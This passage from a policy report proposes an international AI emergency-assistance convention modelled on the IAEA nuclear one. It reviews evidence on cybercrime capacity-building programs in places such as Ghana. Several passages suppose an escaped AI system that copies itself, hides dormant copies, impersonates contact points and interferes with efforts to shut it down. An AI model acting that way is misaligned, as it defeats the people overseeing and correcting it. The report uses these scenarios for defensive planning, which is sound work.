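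Fighting can make it hard even to collect information. During the military attacks on Iran in March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that its emergency center was operating with limited communications. The agency also put a regional monitoring network on alert, and the network had found no unusual radiation by March 2. Instruments in neighboring countries could therefore provide some reassurance without access to the sites.

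### What an AI version would contain

An AI assistance convention could copy most of the nuclear procedure, in which a state requests help, gets a prompt answer and directs the assistance on its territory, under terms agreed in advance. The register would have to list different skills.

| Capability | Who is likely to have it | Could they work remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a server from its internet address | National response teams, network companies | Yes |
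| Blocking one customer's connections | Upstream providers, internet exchanges | Usually |
| Ending a program across many machines | Cloud providers, cluster operators | Only if the management software is still trustworthy |
| Recognizing a copy of the model | Its developer | Yes, with a suitable sample |
| Stopping generators and cutting off racks | Data center engineers | Rarely |

Each entry should state how soon the team can start, which equipment it knows and whether it can bring its own communications. The register could also list equipment, including an isolated computer with an open-weight model like the one Hugging Face used to analyze an intrusion into its systems.

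A center staffed day and night would receive the requests, confirm that each was genuine, check the evidence and look for a match in the register. Existing cyber response teams could serve as the national contact points if each also had a direct line to an official who could give consent. The center should be able to forward a request without waiting for its members to vote, because a vote could use up the time available to stop the system.

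At Lia, the team left one day after the request, which was fast. In the earlier hypothetical example, an AI system needs 30 hours to re-establish itself, so a team that left 24 hours after the request would have only six hours to travel and do its work. Remote help would therefore have to come first. Specialists abroad could help the host's engineers trace and isolate the server while a field team prepared to leave.

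Once the team arrived, it could follow the steps described earlier for a visit by consent. Local staff would close any links the remote specialists had missed and would shut down the machines, while the visitors advised them and watched for signs that the system was still communicating.

Much of this can be rehearsed, as the recovery at Lia was. A host could practice in an ordinary server hall, with one person responsible for each rack, another to give the order to stop, and substitutes ready. The awkward container lid is a reason to rehearse in several real buildings, because a procedure that works in a training room may fail in a crowded hall with unlabeled cables.

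### Proposals for an international body

The best-known proposals to copy the IAEA for AI focus on inspection. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that advanced AI might eventually need a similar agency to inspect systems, require audits and check compliance with safety standards. Such an agency could prevent some emergencies, but it might not have engineers to send when one occurred.

The United Nations came closer to the idea of assistance in December 2023, when its advisory body on AI included coordinating emergency responses among the possible functions of international governance. The body's final report, in September 2024, did not recommend creating an international AI agency. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. These can assess evidence and bring governments together, but neither sends response teams.

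A network of national AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has run joint tests of AI models. Its members have relevant expertise and already know one another, so they could help build a register. But evaluating a model is different from tracing a server or shutting down a data center, and the network was not designed to take emergency calls.

As of late 2026, none of these efforts is publicly known to have produced an AI counterpart to the Assistance Convention, with a register of teams and a center that handles requests for help.

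The nuclear precedent suggests that governments can move quickly once an accident has frightened them. The Assistance Convention entered into force on February 26, 1987, ten months after Chernobyl. Its drafters could build on guidelines for mutual emergency assistance that the IAEA had already been developing. Supporters of an AI convention could likewise prepare a draft, contact list and model action plan now, even if few governments are ready to sign.

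### Where the comparison breaks down

Radiation can be measured, so the team at Lia could tell on the spot that the shielding had worked. The reading above the open container, with both cylinders inside, was 4.6 sieverts per hour. With all four parts of the lid on, it was 12 to 14 microsieverts per hour, more than 300,000 times lower. No instrument can establish that the last copy of an AI model is gone. Responders could search known networks and watch for familiar behavior, but a dormant copy might show no activity.

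The strontium also stayed where the men had left it. The IAEA judged that the recovery could have waited until spring or summer if there were warning signs and local people were informed. Georgia hurried mainly because residents were frightened. Even the two missing sources are a limited problem, because searchers know how many there are and strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity about every 28 years. An escaped AI system could copy itself while a response team waited, and investigators might not know how many copies to look for.

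An AI system might also interfere with the response. A published list of contact points would help a host find assistance, but a hostile system could use it to choose whom to impersonate. The center could publish one general number and keep the names, authentication codes and details of registered teams offline.

The experts also work for different employers. Governments employ many radiation specialists in regulators, laboratories and the armed forces. The people who best understand a leading AI model usually work for the company that built it, and a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer may each know only part of how the machines work. These companies compete with one another. A developer might hesitate to admit a loss of control or show a rival's engineers how its system works, and a host might distrust advice from the company that had caused the emergency.

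The nuclear convention's liability rules protect "persons or other legal entities" acting on behalf of the assisting party, so a government can send private specialists under its own authority. An AI convention could include the same protection and apply its confidentiality rules to trade secrets. Governments of the countries where the main developers and cloud providers are based could also require those companies to keep qualified staff on call. Without that requirement, a government could join the convention and register a team that lacked the only people able to recognize the model.

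## Training and funding before an emergency, and their measured results

At Lia, 33 days passed before Georgia asked for help, and the IAEA then sent a team within a day. A host state could similarly lose time during an AI emergency if its officials did not know how to trace a server, which order to sign or whom to call. Capacity-building is the training, funding and legal help that a state receives beforehand so it can act for itself. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from anti-cybercrime programs, which donors have run for more than 20 years.

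### What the programs provide

In much of this work, foreign advisers help ministries draft laws that make hacking a crime and let investigators obtain computer data. The usual model is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, which countries outside Europe can also join. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the convention had 81 parties by January 2026, and Malaysia received an invitation in 2025.

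The programs also train police, prosecutors and judges, and help governments set up incident-response teams. They run some of the training through national police and judicial academies so that the courses can continue after foreign funding ends.

Each party to the Budapest Convention must keep a contact point open day and night. Investigators can use these contact points to ask another country to preserve data before someone deletes it. A newer protocol would let investigators request some data directly from service providers abroad and would speed up cooperation in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had four by April 2026.

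The largest of these programs are run from a Council of Europe office in Bucharest. In 2025 the office had 47 staff and seven projects, with combined budgets of about €40.8 million over several years. It runs GLACY, its worldwide series of projects, jointly with the European Union. The current phase of GLACY has a budget of €13.25 million through the end of 2028. In this phase, eight countries, including Ghana, Chile and the Philippines, serve as hubs that share their experience with their neighbors, and INTERPOL runs the police training. The Council of Europe reports that GLACY projects reached 129 countries between March 2016 and December 2024.

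The World Bank has a separate trust fund for cybersecurity in low- and middle-income countries. eTrade for all's *World Bank and Partners Announce New Global Fund for Cybersecurity* lists Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as the fund's first donors. The fund pays for assessments, technical advice and staff training.

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) mainly connects donors with governments, companies and researchers. It counts more than 260 participants and has set itself performance indicators for 2025 to 2027 (GFCE, 2025).

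### How Oxford measures a country's capacity

Many of these programs begin with a review by Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) or one of its partners. GCSCC and its partners have carried out more than 140 reviews in over 96 countries, according to the centre's *CMM Reviews Around the World*.

The reviews use a maturity model with five dimensions: policy, culture, knowledge, law and technology. Reviewers place a country at one of five stages on each of about fifty points. In ascending order, the stages are "start-up," "formative," "established," "strategic" and "dynamic." In a typical review, two to four researchers visit for three or four days and hold about ten group discussions with officials, companies, academics and others. The government then comments on the ratings, and both sides must agree on them.

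This procedure catches factual mistakes and encourages governments to use the results. But a government can also argue for a better rating, and discussing an incident-response team cannot replace watching it respond to an incident.

In *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, Creese, Dutton and colleagues used reviews of 73 countries to test whether countries with higher cybersecurity capacity have better results. They converted the stages of capacity in the reviews to a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.67, and 58 countries scored below 2. They then compared the countries statistically, allowing for wealth, the number of internet users and the share of people online.

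The rate of unlicensed software was about 18 percentage points lower in countries one stage higher in capacity. This matters for security because unlicensed copies often miss updates. Individuals, businesses and government also used digital technology more in countries with higher capacity. The study estimated that the rate at which computers encountered malicious software was 5 percentage points lower per stage, but this difference was not statistically significant.

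The software and malware data each covered only about 40 countries, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on malware. It also compared countries at roughly one point in time. Better cybersecurity may encourage people to use the internet, but a country with more internet use also has more reason to invest in cybersecurity. The study did not compare countries that had received foreign help with similar countries that had not.

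### Laws passed and attacks contained

In NRD Cyber Security's *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, Carolin Weisser Harris and Phil Sheriff distinguish between a project's outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what the project directly delivers, such as trained staff, equipment or a new law. Outcomes are the changes in behavior that follow, such as more prosecutions or a smaller share of successful attacks. Impact is the longer-term effect, such as less cybercrime overall.

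The relevant outcome for a host state facing an escaped AI system would be how long it takes to find and stop a server. The main independent evaluation of cybercrime programs measured few outcomes of this kind.

The Council of Europe (2023) commissioned that evaluation from an outside company. It covered the organization's work on cybercrime and human trafficking from 2018 to 2021. The evaluators interviewed 135 people, received 292 survey responses and reviewed more than 300 documents. They found "unequivocal evidence" that the cybercrime work had been highly successful.

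Nine cybercrime projects, with total budgets of about €50.6 million, had contributed to 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and three in practice. The evaluators classed 23 of the legal changes, but only one of the changes in practice, as "intermediate outcomes." Weisser Harris and Sheriff would class new laws as outputs, which makes the evaluation good evidence of outputs but weak evidence that investigators solved more cases. Six of the nine projects were still running, so some later results are missing.

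The ten anti-trafficking projects had only about €5.6 million, but the evaluators counted 160 changes across the field from late 2016 to 2021, 76 of them in practice. They linked the changes mainly to a group of independent experts that visits each country, publishes its findings and returns in later rounds. The cybercrime committee published no such assessments from 2018 to 2021 because it was busy drafting the new protocol. The two fields are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that repeated outside inspection may change what officials do more than training alone does.

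### Whether foreign help caused the new laws

The evaluators also tried to find out why countries changed their cybercrime laws. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves recording which conditions were present in each country and looking for combinations associated with success. The conditions included help from the Council of Europe, media coverage, pressure from civil society and inclusion in national policy.

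Of 41 countries, 37 reported a change in the law. The Council of Europe's help was relevant but not enough by itself, and some countries changed their laws without it. In countries that had this help, media coverage and inclusion in national policy were the most useful additions. In countries that did not, success also depended on pressure from civil society, companies and other international organizations. By contrast, almost four-fifths of the Council's own staff who were surveyed rated its cooperation projects as entirely relevant, while only about a tenth said the same of media pressure.

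Only four countries reported no change (Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany and Panama), which limited what the method could show. Germany is also hardly a suitable case for testing whether poorer countries benefit from help. The evaluators did not assess the quality of the new laws.

Cybercrime law reform is so common that a new law in a country that received help is little evidence that the help caused it. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013-2024* (2024) finds that about 95 percent of UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so. By December 2025, 134 states had criminal provisions broadly in line with the Budapest Convention, up from 70 in 2013. The programs may have caused much of this increase, but this is hard to test because the Bucharest office alone has worked with about 140 countries, which leaves few similar countries without help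 for comparison.

### Ghana from 2016 to 2024

Ghana is one of the best-documented cases of long-term support. It set up a national incident-response team in 2014 and wrote its first cybersecurity strategy in 2016, but the team had few staff and the government had no official contact point for reporting incidents. Hackers broke into the Electoral Commission's website that year, aiming to display false results.

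The president announced reforms in 2017. Collett and de Salins (2023), in *Ghana*, describe how a cybersecurity office with three staff grew into an authority with more than a hundred:

| Year | Staff | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | New secretariat, national adviser and council of ministers |
| 2018 | 16 | Oxford review completed; Ghana ratifies the Budapest Convention |
| 2020 | 30 | New law creates the Cyber Security Authority and secures its budget |
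| 2022 | More than 50 | Ransomware attack on the electricity sector |
| 2023 | More than 100 | Licensing of private security firms begins |

The Oxford review had placed Ghana at the "formative" stage. By 2023, the authority had helped train more than 51,000 civil servants, and people had used its new reporting channels more than 50,000 times. Response teams for government, finance and telecommunications were operating. Ghana rose from 86th to 43rd in the Global Cybersecurity Index between 2017 and 2021, and scored 99.27 out of 100 in the 2024 edition, according to allAfrica.

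Ghana's institutions clearly grew, and few of its neighbors had anything similar. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies counted only 21 African countries with the equivalent of a national response team. But Ghana's place in the index's top tier does not show how well it would handle an attack, because Indonesia was also in that tier when its government data center turned out to have almost no backups.

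The 2022 electricity attack, which left some customers without power for up to a week, is more informative. Collett and de Salins credit the authority with coordinating an immediate response and argue that the damage would have been much worse before the reforms. Their argument is plausible because the national response team had little capacity in 2016, but they do not compare the response with an earlier attack or a similar one in another country.

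Almost everyone who describes Ghana's progress also had a part in it. The World Bank's trust fund paid for Collett and de Salins's study, and they wrote it with the authority's staff. The Ghanaian government approved and contributed to the other main account, GCSCC's *Ghana* (2024), which calls Oxford's own review pivotal. That account also credits the United States with helping to create the authority and the national response team, and mentions help from Britain, UNICEF and the Council of Europe.

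The funding is equally hard to connect to results. Three World Bank projects in Ghana since 2006 totaled $498 million, of which about $20 million was earmarked for cybersecurity. But Ghana also spent its own money, and its leaders wanted the reforms. The case shows that a committed government can build a national agency in about six years with outside support, but it doesn't show how far Ghana would have got without it.

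### A fairer test

In *A Tale of Two Conferences*, Sheriff (2025) says there is only weak evidence that cybersecurity capacity-building works. He reviewed the field and found that researchers very rarely attempt randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets help first.

Skeptics reply that the effects are too diffuse to measure, that outside events can obscure them, and that evaluation would take money from stretched budgets. Sheriff accepts that randomized trials may sometimes be unrealistic, but points out that people could have raised similar objections in education, policing and development, where researchers found workable methods.

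GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* reports that the field has not agreed on how to classify its projects, what results to expect or which data to use. GCSCC wants to develop common methods but expects to need outside contributions to complete all of the work.

The drill suggested earlier, in which a response team has to trace and stop a harmless program on a rented server, would give such a trial a clear outcome to measure. Suppose that 30 countries ask for training and a donor can pay for 15 in the first year. A lottery chooses the 15, and all 30 run the drill before the training and again a year later. With invented figures, the average time falls from 40 hours to 22 in the trained countries and from 41 to 35 in those still waiting. The estimated effect is:

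*(40 − 22) − (41 − 35) = 12 hours*

Without the waiting group, the donor would have claimed an improvement of 18 hours, although six of those hours probably came from practice and from improvements that would have happened anyway. Every country would eventually get help, and the organizers could publish only the averages to avoid embarrassing any government. With 15 countries in each group, one or two unusual results could still distort the comparison, so each country would need to run several drills.

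### Staff losses, overlapping donors and misused laws

Trained people often leave for better pay. GCSCC's *Our Knowledge Contributions and Impact 2019-2020* describes a brain drain of qualified staff to richer countries. Aid organizations have the same problem. The Council of Europe's evaluators found two recent cases where its project offices paid much less than other organizations in the same country, which made it harder to recruit and keep staff.

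When an engineer leaves the government for a local network company or data center, the loss may be smaller than it looks, because the country keeps the skill and the response team gains a contact in the industry. A move abroad is harder to make up for. Secure funding like that of Ghana's authority makes it easier to offer permanent jobs, and academies that train new people every year can replace some of those who leave.

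Donors also hinder one another. *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, a paper published by the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes a fragmented system with weak coordination. A small ministry may have to host several assessments by different donors, which take its few specialists away from their normal work. The GFCE exists partly to prevent this, but it can't order a donor to drop a project. Some overlap is useful because a country with several donors is less exposed when one stops paying.

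A new law may also change little in practice. The Council of Europe's global survey found that many countries still lacked adequate procedural powers to preserve, search and seize electronic data. A country can therefore make hacking a crime without giving investigators a quick way to get the records that identify a server's tenant. Supporters can fairly answer that legislation has to come first, because police need a law to enforce.

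The most serious objection is that governments use cybercrime laws against their critics. Nigeria, one of the countries that GLACY supported, passed a Cybercrimes Act in 2015 that vaguely defined offenses for online messages. West Africa's regional court ordered the government to change the act because it violated freedom of expression. Parliament narrowed the act in February 2024, but that May police held the investigative journalist Daniel Ojukwu for more than a week over alleged violations of it.

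The Budapest Convention does not require states to ban false or annoying messages, and it subjects investigative powers to human rights safeguards. But foreign advisers cannot control what else a parliament puts into the same law. One response is to include civil society groups in the drafting. Britain paid for such groups to take part in Ghana's policymaking, according to *Ghanaian government and civil society develop new cybersecurity policy and strategy together* (2021). The Council of Europe has been less successful at including them, since digital rights groups complained that it did not listen to them when it drafted its new protocol.

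An AI shutdown law would carry a similar risk. An official who could switch off any "dangerous" system could shut down an opposition party's chatbot or the server that hosts a newspaper. Limiting the power to systems outside their operator's control, and requiring a judge to review orders within days, would make abuse harder without delaying the first order.

### The money after 2025

Long-term programs depend on a few donors, as the American aid cuts of 2025 showed. President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid on January 20. His administration then canceled more than 80 percent of the programs run by the US Agency for International Development, and in July the State Department took over the rest.

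American officials told the Council of Europe on January 28 that they were pausing their funding for its Octopus project, and on March 13 that they had lifted the suspension. Octopus also supports the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention. As of May 2026, the Council had not secured enough money to continue the project beyond the end of the year.

Other donors have replaced some of the lost American support. The EU remains the Bucharest office's main funder and extended GLACY in 2025 with another €7.7 million. Saudi Arabia launched a global capacity-building initiative with several UN agencies that year, according to Zawya's *Securing infrastructure, enabling growth* (2025). But new funds do not necessarily help the countries that lost American projects, and donors may favor their allies or their own companies' technology.

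The United Nations has also taken on a larger role through its Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The convention had 74 signatories by the end of 2025 and takes effect after 40 states ratify it. It provides for a 24-hour contact network and for states to consider giving each other the widest measure of technical assistance, according to their capacity, but it does not require them to give any. The Council of Europe sees a need for joint training with the UN to make sure that governments apply the treaty's human rights safeguards.

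The permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, which states agreed to in July 2025, has a working group on capacity-building. The group gives poorer countries a regular place to describe what they need, but like the treaty, it does not guarantee funding.

### Which skills would help against an AI system

Cybercrime training would help most with finding the server. Police and response teams already learn to trace internet addresses, request customer records and deal with foreign service providers. An officer who has done this for a fraud case could start searching for an escaped AI system the same way.

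The later steps have less in common. Cybercrime investigators mainly want evidence, and may leave a suspect's server running for weeks to see who connects to it. An AI system could make another copy of itself with every extra hour it runs. Officers would need to practice giving up some evidence to stop the system sooner.

| Usual training or support | What it could speed up | What an AI emergency would also require |
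|---|---|---|
| Contact points open day and night | Finding the server | A direct line to someone who can order a shutdown |
| Laws on obtaining and seizing data | Deciding | A clear power to stop a customer's program |
| Courses for judges | Deciding | Orders within an hour, often on incomplete evidence |
| Response-team exercises | Finding the server and cutting it off | Practice with cloud management software, AI clusters and generators |

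Training and funding would not help a government reach a site behind a front line. Training is best suited to states that lack the legal, institutional or technical means to act, but even there it cannot make up for a cloud provider that refuses to cooperate.

Programs about AI are starting to appear, but they have other purposes. The Bucharest office added AI to its training in 2025, including the use of AI in investigations. The Budapest Convention's committee set up a working group on AI the same year. In 2023, UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure regulator began a project to prepare European authorities to supervise AI. In Mongolia and Cyprus, Oxford's GCSCC has tried out a measure of how ready countries are for AI-related cybersecurity risks. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), from the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, describes a fund that can finance work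 on AI governance and had $8.6 million committed for all its activities as of March 2026.

None of these programs is publicly known to train officials to find and shut down an AI system. Adding that task to an existing exercise might be the quickest way to start. The Council of Europe runs a yearly exercise for Eastern European investigators, which dealt with election interference in 2025. The organizers could include the rented-server drill, with the server in one participating country and the investigators in the others.
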